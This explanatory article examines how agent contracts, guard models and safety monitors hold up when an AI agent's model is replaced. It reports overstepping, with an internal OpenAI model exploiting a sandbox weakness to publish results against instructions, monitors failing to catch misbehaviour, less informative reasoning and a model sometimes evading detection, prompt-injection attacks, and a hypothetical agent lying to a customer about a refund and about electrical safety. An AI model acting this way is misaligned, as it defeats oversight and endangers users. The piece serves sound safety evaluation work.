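ContrAgent handles obligations differently from prohibitions. A monitor that only halts runs can't enforce a rule such as "a confirmation message eventually follows every refund". ContrAgent keeps the obligation open and reminds the agent when the session is about to end. The reminder works only if the model follows it, and ContrAgent records a failure if the message is never sent.

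A language model can draft these formulas from a policy document, so people don't have to write them by hand. A deterministic step ties the draft to the fixed vocabulary, and a translation back into English lets a person check it. Software then looks for rules that contradict each other, such as "at most five transfers" and "more than seven transfers". All the experiments used rules that people had reviewed, so the results don't show how often an unreviewed translation would be correct.

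### Tests of ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, one live and three using recorded runs. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the implementation started from that company's software.

| Benchmark | Measure | ContrAgent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench (live) | Permitted tasks completed / forbidden tasks stopped | 90% / 98% | No rules: 91% / 32%. Rules in the prompt: 64% / 94%. Second model as judge: 24% / 98% |
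| AgentDojo (replay) | Attacks that succeed against GPT-4o | 11.1% | No defence: 47.7%. Classifier: 7.95%. Model that removes unneeded tools: 6.84%. LlamaFirewall (a guardrail): 1.75% |
| R-Judge (replay) | F1 for detecting unsafe records | 91.8% | GPT-4o: 74.4%. Humans: about 89% |
| τ²-bench (replay) | Tasks that Claude 3.7 solves four times out of four | 0% without breaking a rule | 25–60% by outcome alone |

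(F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe items found.)

SOPBench gives the strongest evidence because the agent was running and could respond to a block. It covers seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library, and Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse too often. It completed 87% of permitted tasks when there were one or two rules, but only 18% when there were ten or more. With ContrAgent, completion never fell below 77%.

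The AgentDojo benchmark hides an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. ContrAgent blocked a call with outside effects if its target came from such material, the user had not named that target, and it was not on a list of targets that the task legitimately needed. Xiao and colleagues took part of that list from the benchmark's reference solutions, and anyone deploying ContrAgent would have to write their own. The classifier, the tool-removing model and LlamaFirewall all stopped more attacks than ContrAgent. The agent completed only 41.9% of ordinary tasks with the classifier, compared with 71.8% with ContrAgent. The tool-removing model matched ContrAgent on ordinary tasks and took about half a second per call. LlamaFirewall let only 1.75% of attacks succeed, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with it. A ContrAgent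 variant that learned its rules from the recorded attacks let only 0.79% succeed, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks.

The τ²-bench result depends largely on one rule. Its three policies all forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke this rule in at least 97% of the runs that otherwise passed. Without that rule, it solved 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks cleanly in the three settings.

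The checks are fast. On a laptop with up to 65 contracts loaded, the median check before a call took between 0.1 and 0.6 milliseconds for the three benchmarks with per-call timings. On SOPBench, the whole system added 0.135 seconds to a task that took about two seconds, while the second model added 1.34 seconds.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the live test with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using the same contracts. Safety stayed at 98% with ContrAgent but fell from 94% to 45% when the rules were in the prompt. Completion with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68% because the weaker model managed less of the work.

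They also replayed SOPBench runs from 23 models. The rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and at worst 4.5%. The share of unsafe runs that they caught varied far more:

| Model | Unsafe runs in the sample | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 420 | 81.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 417 | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 179 | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 54.7% |

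Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that the rules didn't cover, which would mean that models differ in how often they break those requirements. It is harder to explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest share, when live enforcement stopped 98% of forbidden tasks with that model. Although the two tests use different samples and scores, the low share is a reason not to take 98% as the rate at which such rules catch violations in general.

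### AgentSpec and VIGIL

Two other systems enforce contracts on actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so, the system asks the user. In the paper's tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios, with a delay of milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios.

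AgentSpec can enforce a rule by having a language model examine its own plan. A rule enforced this way still triggers correctly after the model is replaced, but what happens next depends on the new model.

AgentSpec makes its decision at the moment the agent proposes the triggering action. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGIL* that some violations show only across several steps. In their example, an agent processing video from a car estimates how the camera moved and passes the estimate to the next step without validating it. Each call is normal by itself, so the rule has to require that a validation come before the use and that both concern the same estimate. VIGIL records the run as a list of facts, translates the rule into a logical formula over them, and uses a solver to check whether the facts and the formula are consistent.

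Li and colleagues compared four systems on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule:

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent (a permission list for tool calls) | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

They assembled this set to contain violations that span several steps, which favours VIGIL. On two public benchmarks where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL led by less than half an F1 point.

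VIGIL missed a violation when the agent ran `secure_archive.py`, a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those two steps, but VIGIL recorded only that the script ran, not the steps inside it. VIGIL also raised a false alarm over a single rescheduled meeting, because the policy restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar and the translation into logic lost the word "bulk".

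Replacing a model can also change that translation. VIGIL's solver is deterministic, but Claude Opus 4.6 drafts the formulas, using the actions and values that appear in the run. A new agent model that uses different commands can therefore lead to a different formula for the same policy, as can replacing Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated policies, which would keep the rule fixed when the agent's model changes. It would also save time, since drafting takes about 4 of VIGIL's 4.4 seconds per run.

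### Contracts on how a model tends to behave

A shop also wants its agent to be polite, explain its decisions and stay on the subject, but no agent always does. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, therefore divides a contract's constraints into hard and soft ones. A hard constraint must hold at every step, and one violation breaks the contract. A soft constraint may fail for a while if the agent recovers. A contract also contains preconditions for starting the session and recovery actions for soft violations, such as prompting the model again with a correction.

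Let *C*hard(*t*) and *C*soft(*t*) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that hold at step *t*. An agent (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies the contract over sessions of a given length if two things are true, assuming that the preconditions held at the start:

1. With probability at least *p*, *C*hard(*t*) = 1 at every step of the session.
2. With probability at least *p*, whenever *C*soft(*t*) falls below 1 − *δ*, it returns to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps.

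*p* is the required reliability, *δ* is the share of soft constraints that may fail without consequence, and *k* is the time allowed for recovery.

Suppose the refund agent has two hard constraints (no unapproved refund, no disclosure of another customer's data) and five soft ones about tone and clarity. The shop sets *δ* = 0.2 and *k* = 2, so a soft score below 0.8 has to recover within two turns. An invented session might go like this:

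| Turn | Hard constraints met | Soft constraints met | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

The score drops below 0.8 at turn 2 and recovers at turn 4, the last turn allowed, so the session passes. With *k* = 1 it would fail. One session gives little information about *p*. If 97 of 100 sessions met the hard condition and 93 met the soft one, the shop could estimate *p* at about 0.93, before allowing for sampling error.

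Bhardwaj adds a drift score, which measures how far the agent has moved from its expected behaviour:

*D*(*t*) = *w*c × (weighted share of constraints violated) + *w*d × JSD(recent actions, reference actions).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Here it compares the agent's recent actions with reference actions from a session in which the agent complied. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives default weights of 0.6 for the share of constraints that fail and 0.4 for the divergence. At turn 2 of the invented session, two of seven equally weighted constraints fail, a share of 0.29. If half of the reference actions are order lookups and half are replies, but only a quarter of the recent actions are lookups, the divergence is about 0.05. The drift score is then 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 0.05,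 or about 0.19.

The second term is meant as an early warning, since an agent's behaviour may change before it breaks a rule. After a model swap, it can also give a false warning. If the old model looked up each order twice and the new one looks it up once, the new model will drift from the old reference while still following every rule.

### What the first paper measured

Bhardwaj tested one contract, for a financial adviser, on seven models from six vendors. Each model ran 30 six-turn sessions with the contract and 30 without it. In the sessions with the contract, the prompt contained the rules, and a monitor prompted the model to correct soft violations. GPT-4o-mini checked each reply in both conditions against 12 constraints.

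| Model | Hard compliance with contract | Without | Soft violations per session with contract | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 6.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.57 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 5.23 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 6.10 | 0.03 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 0.989 | 0.986 | 6.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 6.50 | 0.30 |
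| Mistral Large 3 | 0.882 | 0.838 | 6.83 | 0.20 |

Hard compliance improved slightly or stayed at its maximum. Soft compliance appeared to get worse, since agents with a contract committed about six violations per session and agents without one almost none. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, in which the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is hard to accept because, by Bhardwaj's own account, the same evaluator later checked the uncontracted sessions against the same constraints, so it should have found any violations in them. Perhaps the long list of rules made the replies worse, or the scoring treated the two conditions differently in practice. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that the contract improved soft behaviour.

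The table also doesn't contain *p*. Hard compliance here is the average share of constraints that hold, but a session breaks the contract if a single constraint fails in any of its six turns. An agent with an average hard compliance of 0.946 could therefore have a much lower share of sessions without a violation.

For longer sessions, Bhardwaj reports drift scores below 0.27. The frontier models recovered from every soft violation, but recovery rates across all the tested models ranged from 17% to 100%. In Bhardwaj's illustration, an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the session ends with no unrepaired violations at least 95% of the time. With an identically worded contract and the same assumptions, a recovery rate of 17% gives about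 43%.

Bhardwaj also proves a bound on drift. In the proof, an agent's drift grows at a rate *α* and enforcement pulls it back at a rate *γ* times its current value, with random noise added. Average drift then settles at *α*/*γ*. This result is correct for the equation, but *α* and *γ* depend on the particular agent and recovery method, and someone has to measure them.

### Which contracts carry over to a new model

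The two kinds of contract depend on the model in different ways. ContrAgent computes an action contract's verdict only from the events recorded during a run, without using the model's weights, vendor or version. If the new model uses the same tools in the same format, the text of the contract and its checker can be reused unchanged.

A contract on tendencies contains a probability:

*p*(*M*, *Q*) = the probability that *C*(*τ*) is a pass, when *τ* comes from model *M* on tasks drawn from *Q*.

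Replacing *M* changes the distribution of *τ*, so the old estimate of *p* describes a system that the shop no longer runs. A change in *Q* has the same effect. An agent that keeps its soft constraints with customers in March may not do so in December, when most of them are asking about late presents. The shop can keep the contract's wording, as Song's method requires, but it has to estimate *p* again. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes its own framework, which enforces rules deterministically at the runtime boundary, from the statistical guarantees of Agent Behavioral Contracts.

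A team that combines agents still has to make the measurement. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of one model mostly fail on the same tasks, so the team can't just multiply the two agents' probabilities.

Measuring how much an action contract achieves does involve a probability. In the replays of 23 models, the same rules caught between 55% and 100% of unsafe runs. In the retail setting of τ²-bench, o4-mini broke none of the rules in any of four attempts on 92% of tasks. Claude 3.7 managed this on no task, mostly because it writes to the customer and calls a tool in the same turn. If a shop used these rules as live gates and moved from o4-mini to Claude 3.7, its wrapper would interrupt nearly every conversation. The verdict on each run carries over to the new model, and with it the guarantee that the wrapper stops every call that breaks a rule. How often the wrapper interrupts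 the agent, and how much harm falls outside the rules, depend on the model.

Some predicates also depend on the model more than their form suggests. ContrAgent can test whether the agent's reply matches a text pattern. This test is deterministic and will run on any model, but a pattern written to catch "your refund has been issued" won't catch "the money is on its way". ContrAgent's protection against hidden instructions has the same weakness. It recognises an attacker's address if the agent copies it, even with some decoration, but it doesn't track information that the model has rewritten. Predicates about tool names, amounts and counts are safer in this respect because the payment system sets their format.

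*Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes contracts that limit the resources an agent may consume, including how long it may run. A wrapper can enforce such a limit on any model with a counter or a clock. But a limit that was ample for the old model may cut off a new one that reasons for longer.

Xiao and colleagues point out that a related system, Agent-C, checks its temporal rules while the model is generating text, which requires control over individual tokens. Deployers who use a hosted model usually don't have that control, so even if the rules can be moved to such a model, Agent-C's method of enforcing them usually can't.

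Finally, a contract on a model's tendencies can fail to carry over because of the service that hosts the model. When Bhardwaj put the contract's rules into the prompt, the default content filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions, apparently because of phrases such as "prohibited" and "session termination". Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and choose a less restrictive filter. A contract in the prompt is part of the model's input, so its effect depends on everything else that processes that input. The model used to check the contract may also need replacing. Bhardwaj used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each constraint held, and OpenAI will shut that model down in January 2027.

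### Whether a contract needs a definition of harm

One objection is that the most important requirements can't be put into a contract. People want agents that don't harm or deceive anyone, but no formula over tool calls defines "harmful" or "deceptive". Whether a sentence deceives depends on what the speaker knows and what the listener will conclude from it. The evidence supports this part of the objection. Xiao and colleagues report that the unsafe R-Judge records ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of their meaning, and they say that harm in free text needs a separate check. Bhardwaj can include constraints such as "professional tone" only by using GPT-4o-mini to check whether they hold, so the working definition of "professional" depends on how that model applies the rubric.

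The usual reply is that a contract can limit an agent's authority without defining harm. If the refund agent can pay at most $42 per approval, and staff grant at most 20 approvals a day, the shop can lose no more than $840 a day through refunds. That limit holds for any model, whether the agent is confused, under an attacker's influence or deliberately dishonest. The AgentDojo rules similarly restrict where a recipient's address can come from, without defining an attack, and they cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%.

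The reply is a good one where harm requires a power that the shop can withhold, but tight limits also prevent legitimate work. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Progent's permission list led it to block 47 of 80 benign runs, since the policies rarely listed every safe command. People also still have to make judgements about harm. Someone chose $42 and 20 approvals because a loss of $840 seemed tolerable, and Wang and colleagues similarly note that an unreviewed transfer may be acceptable in one organisation and unsafe in another. The contract lets people make that judgement once, in advance, instead of leaving it to a classifier on every call.

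Limiting an agent's authority doesn't prevent harm that the agent can do with only the authority its task requires. In the AgentDojo replays, 82% of the attacks that got past ContrAgent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others had it answer the attacker in its reply. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

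### A compliant agent that does wrong

Suppose the shop has fixed the gaps in its refund contract, so that each refund needs its own approval, may not exceed $42, and must go to the account that paid for the order. A customer writes that her $40 kettle arrived with a damaged cord. She asks for her money back and asks whether she can use the kettle until a new one arrives.

The agent looks up the order, requests an approval, receives it and refunds $25 to the right account. It then tells the customer that $25 is the most the shop can pay for a damaged item and that the kettle is safe to use if she keeps the cord dry. Both statements are false, because the approval covered the full $40 and a damaged cord can give her an electric shock.

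Every event in this run satisfies the contract. The automaton moves from Waiting to Approved and stays there, so the report shows no violations. The old model may never have written such a reply, in which case the shop had no reason to notice that the contract allowed it.

The shop can fix part of this by requiring the refund to equal the approved amount, which is another comparison between two recorded numbers and would work with any model. It could also have the wrapper, instead of the model, write the sentence about the maximum, using the amount and the reason from the approval record. The shop can't handle the advice about the cord this way, because it can't list every dangerous thing an agent might say about a kettle, and a rule against all safety advice would also stop the agent from telling her to unplug it. To catch that advice, something has to read the reply and judge what it means.

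## Monitors that judge text, reasoning and patterns of action

A guard model is the usual tool for judging a reply like the one about the kettle. Because a guard reads only text, the shop can put the same one behind any language model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the advantages of guards, noting that a team can update the guard and the agent's model separately and add a guard to an existing system without retraining anything.

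The guard's error rates don't carry over so easily to a new model. Its developer trained it on text from particular models and measured its errors on similar text. A new model may write longer replies, use another tone or language, or make mistakes the old one never made, and the old measurements don't cover these changes.

### One guard on several models' text

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated the effect of style. They took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. A human annotator's labels for the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original ones. Four openly available guards missed these shares of the harmful responses:

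| Guard | Original | Bullet list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

WildGuard's rise from 2% to 12% is a difference of five responses out of 50 harmful ones. Llama Guard missed no more of the stories than of the originals, but its false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to each response, three of the guards missed more of the harmful responses, while ShieldGemma missed fewer.

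Few deployers will switch to a model that answers everything as a story, so the differences between real models matter more. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 judge the same 3,534 answers to clinical questions. The judges agreed on 67% of the answers, but only GPT-5.4-nano called the answer unsafe in 1,147 cases, and only Sonnet did in 15. The gap between their unsafe rates was 54 percentage points for answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash and under 5 for answers by Grok 4.3. The paper concludes that GPT-5.4-nano's over-flagging depends on the model it judges. This is probably right, although part of the spread could come from how many unsafe answers each model gave, since a judge has little room to over-flag a model that is usually unsafe. Either way, a deployer that used GPT-5.4-nano as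 its monitor and switched from Grok to Gemini could see a jump in flags that is only weak evidence about Gemini's safety.

A deployer can't solve this by looking up which models are easy to guard, because the answer depends on the guard. In a study by She and colleagues, five guards judged 54,179 responses by eight models to harmful queries. They judged each response twice, once with the bare query and once with harmless Wikipedia passages added to it. The response was the same, so the verdict should have stayed the same, but it changed in 8.4% of cases on average. The rate depended on which model had written the response, and the models ranked differently for different guards. Responses by Gemma 7B produced the fewest changes for two versions of Llama Guard and the most for gpt-oss-20B. The rate measures consistency, not accuracy, but She and colleagues also checked 150 of the changed verdicts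 by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

The worst result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four guards with human labels for responses by four open-weight models, mostly to attack prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. On average, the guards did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already called harmful, and they agreed with that judge on just 1,437 of 6,642. The test therefore consists largely of disputed cases, and the guards would presumably do much better on a shop's ordinary traffic. The result is still a reason for caution about relying on an automatic judge to decide whether a new model is safer than the old one.

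A guard's performance also depends on which model wrote its training data. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard for finance, medicine and law whose harmful training examples came from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. When the researchers had a stronger 24-billion-parameter model write them instead, the guard's F1 score rose on their specialist test and fell slightly on public benchmarks. A guard trained on text from weak models may therefore be worse at catching the more competent harmful answers of a strong one.

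### ProbGuard and the risk of what comes next

A guard judges the text in front of it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, described a monitor, since renamed ProbGuard, that estimates where a run is heading. It works in four steps:

1. It collects past runs of the agent.
2. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts. Each combination of answers is a state.
3. It counts how often the agent went from each state to each other state and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.
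4. While the agent works, it looks up the current state, computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from there, and intervenes if this exceeds a limit.

In Wang and Sun's example, a household robot must not run a microwave with a fork inside. The learned chain puts the chance of breaking this rule at 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 5%, the monitor intervenes while the microwave is still off.

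In simulated household tasks, the robot reached an unsafe state in 40.6% of runs without a monitor and in 19.8% with AgentSpec's rules. When ProbGuard was set to stop the robot at a predicted risk of 10%, the robot reached an unsafe state in 2.6% of runs but finished only 10.4% of its tasks, down from 59.4%. When ProbGuard instead prompted the robot's model to reconsider, without stopping the robot, it reached an unsafe state in 14.1% of runs and finished 47.7% of its tasks.

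Wang and Sun also report that ProbGuard predicted every violation in seven driving scenarios when the limit was 30%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because, in the scenario for which they list the probabilities, the collision risk is above 41% in every state where the car is still on its way, so a 30% limit raises an alarm in all of those states.

A shop could build the same kind of monitor for its refund agent with three states. In *Checked*, the agent has compared the claim with the order. In *Unchecked*, it is preparing a refund without making that comparison, perhaps because the customer has just added a second item. *Wrong refund* is the unsafe state. The probabilities below are invented. In this example, the monitor has learned the old model's probabilities.

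| Transition | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Checked to Checked | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Checked to Unchecked | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unchecked to Checked | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Unchecked to Wrong refund | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Suppose the monitor intervenes when the risk of a wrong refund within the next two steps exceeds 20%. The old model's risk is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 from Checked. Its risk is 0.10 from Unchecked, because a run that first returns to Checked can't reach a wrong refund by the second step. The monitor therefore lets the agent continue in both states, which is reasonable because the old model nearly always goes back and checks.

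The new model usually doesn't go back. Its real risk from Unchecked is 0.60, three times the limit, but the monitor still computes 0.10, which was correct for the old model, and does nothing. The code runs without an error because the three states still describe every conversation and the table has an entry for each of them.

ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee that its risk estimates are close to the truth if it has observed enough transitions. In Wang and Sun's worked example, which uses a chain with ten states, limiting the error to five percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 1,087 observed transitions out of a single state. The guarantee assumes that all transitions come from one unchanging distribution, so observations of the old model no longer count towards the total after a swap.

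A new model may also enter states that the old one never visited. ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every permitted transition so that rare transitions don't get a probability of zero. In a state without any observations, only these constants are counted, so every permitted next state gets the same probability and the monitor reports a risk based on no evidence. The shop can therefore keep its list of states after a swap, but it has to count the transitions again, preferably in a test environment where a wrong refund costs nothing.

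### Conformal calibration and CRC Monitor

CRC Monitor makes no predictions about later steps. It offers a principled way to choose a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, have a separate model, the verifier, score after each step how likely the output is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold *λ*. The deployer decides on an acceptable false-alarm rate *ε*, collects *n* transcripts known to be safe, and picks the highest *λ* for which

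*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(*λ*) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*,

where *R*(*λ*) is the share of those safe transcripts that would have set off the alarm. With 100 safe transcripts and a limit of 5%, the rule allows four false alarms, because (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5% and (5 + 1)/101 is not. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next safe transcript is itself a false alarm.

The monitor is named after this method, conformal risk control. The method guarantees that the false-alarm rate, averaged over all the calibration sets the deployer might have drawn, stays at or below *ε*. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate below *ε* for all but a small, preset share of calibration sets. The stricter version usually needs more data and sets a lower threshold, so it catches less.

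Both versions assume that the calibration transcripts and the next one are exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the same method to controllers, defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. If someone shuffled the next safe transcript in among the 100 old ones, nobody could pick it out better than by chance. Its score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, which the formula requires.

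After a swap, 100 transcripts come from the old model and the next one comes from the new model. If the verifier tends to score the new model's safe replies lower, they will rank near the bottom too often, and the shop will get more than 5% false alarms. If the verifier scores everything the new model writes higher, false alarms will stay below the limit, but the monitor will miss harmful replies. In both cases, the theorem no longer applies to the shop because the swap has broken its assumption. A change in the customers can also break it.

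Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, the monitor caught about 75% of Haiku's wrong solutions and 80% of Mistral's, according to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI. Calibration and test data came from the same distribution, so the experiment shows that the method works for either model, but not that a threshold calibrated on one would work for the other.

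Those rates look alike, but they would mean very different things to a reviewer. Applied to 1,000 problems, and assuming that false alarms reach the full 20%, they give:

| | Mistral 7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 260 | 900 |
| Wrong solutions | 740 | 100 |
| False alarms | 52 | 180 |
| Wrong solutions caught | 592 | 75 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 92% | 29% |

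If a shop replaced Mistral with Haiku and recalibrated its monitor perfectly, the alarms in its queue would go from nearly all correct to mostly false, because Haiku makes fewer mistakes. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss them, so the shop should probably choose a lower *ε* after such an upgrade.

Limiting false alarms also doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches much of the harm. At the same 20% limit, a verifier fine-tuned for one dataset of harmful outputs caught about 99.5% of them, while Llama Guard, used as the verifier for a different set of conversations, caught only 32%. Recalibrating on the new model's safe transcripts therefore restores the limit on false alarms but leaves the detection rate unknown. The method from Schirmer and colleagues can limit missed detections instead, but the shop would then need labelled unsafe outputs, which will be scarce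 if the new model behaves well.

Conformal risk control has weighted versions for data that are not exchangeable, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) lists among recent extensions. These could in principle use old transcripts after a model swap. But the shop would first have to know which old transcripts resemble the new model's, and it can't judge that until the new model has produced some.

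### Reading the model's reasoning

A monitor that reads written reasoning can work with a new model only if it receives that model's reasoning, which it won't if the new host hides it, and if a plan to do something wrong leaves traces in the reasoning. The second condition is harder to check, because reasoning without those traces can be just as long and fluent as reasoning that contains them.

Guards that can read a model's reasoning still judge it less well than prompts or final answers. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on the output of reasoning models and found average F1 scores of 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for final answers and 66.3% for reasoning. All 18 did better on Chinese reasoning than on English reasoning, so a new model that reasons in a different language could change a guard's error rates even if it still answered in English. *ReasoningShield* (2025) presents a guard trained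 on reasoning and tests it partly on reasoning from four commercial models absent from its training data. Anyone planning a swap should look for this kind of test, since the next model will also be absent from the guard's training data.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't find evidence that the reasoning doesn't contain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's monitorability is lower than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, attributes this to the written reasoning containing less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The card also says that the decrease appears at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, so it doesn't seem to result merely from Astra writing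 less. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes avoid detection by OpenAI's monitors.

The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is good news if the flags were based on what the model did, but if they were based partly on what it wrote in its reasoning, some of the drop could reflect less informative reasoning. A deployer who sees fewer flags after an upgrade faces the same ambiguity and can reduce it by checking outcomes that don't depend on the reasoning, such as which files the agent changed or which refunds it paid. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond reading the reasoning.

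Future models may write down less of their reasoning, leaving monitors less to check. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes the network's internal state through the same layers several times, so the model does more of its computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they expected other companies to extend the technique until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without such a standard, organizations that rely on reasoning monitors have no assurance that their vendor's next model will still reason in readable text.

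### Watching whole sequences of actions

Actions remain observable when reasoning doesn't, but a monitor that judges actions one at a time can also become inadequate when the model is replaced. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, was supposed to prevent this, and earlier models had given up at that point. The new model kept trying for an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted the results publicly.

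The sandbox had always had this weakness, but no earlier model had exposed it. OpenAI also describes a case of the kind VIGIL looks for, an unacceptable sequence of steps that each looked acceptable on their own.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

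The post gives no counts, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the detection rate is unknown. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect. If it hadn't, "low severity" might have been the wrong label. OpenAI says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less.

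In September, OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all tool-using work by Astra outside the company, which it says takes significant compute. A smaller deployer can apply the same idea with less compute if it knows which sequences of actions to worry about. For instance, the refund agent's wrapper could send a conversation to a reviewer after three refused calls in a row. If the old model always gave up after one refusal, the shop would never have needed this rule, but a new model might keep retrying. The number of retries after a refusal is therefore one of the first things to compare when a new model arrives.

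### Whether the monitor and the agent should share a model

Using one model as both agent and monitor has practical advantages. The shop deals with one vendor and one retirement date, and the monitor is as capable as the agent it checks. A much weaker monitor may be unable to interpret the agent's actions. But two copies of a model may have the same blind spots. If a model treats a kettle with a damaged cord as safe as long as the cord stays dry, it will probably also approve a reply that says so.

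Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how far blind spots overlap across 18,000 missions, divided equally among three kinds of agent pair. In each mission, one agent did part of the work and handed it to a second, and a program without any language model checked each agent against its contract. When the pair was two copies of Mistral Small, the first copy failed 39.4% of missions and the second failed 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. They failed together on 90.0% of the missions where either failed.

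| Pair | Missions where either failed | Both failed | First agent failed, second succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 2,418 | 2,177 (90.0%) | 189 |
| Two models from one vendor | 3,112 | 2,289 (73.6%) | 66 |
| Two models from different vendors | 2,501 | 1,987 (79.4%) | 289 |

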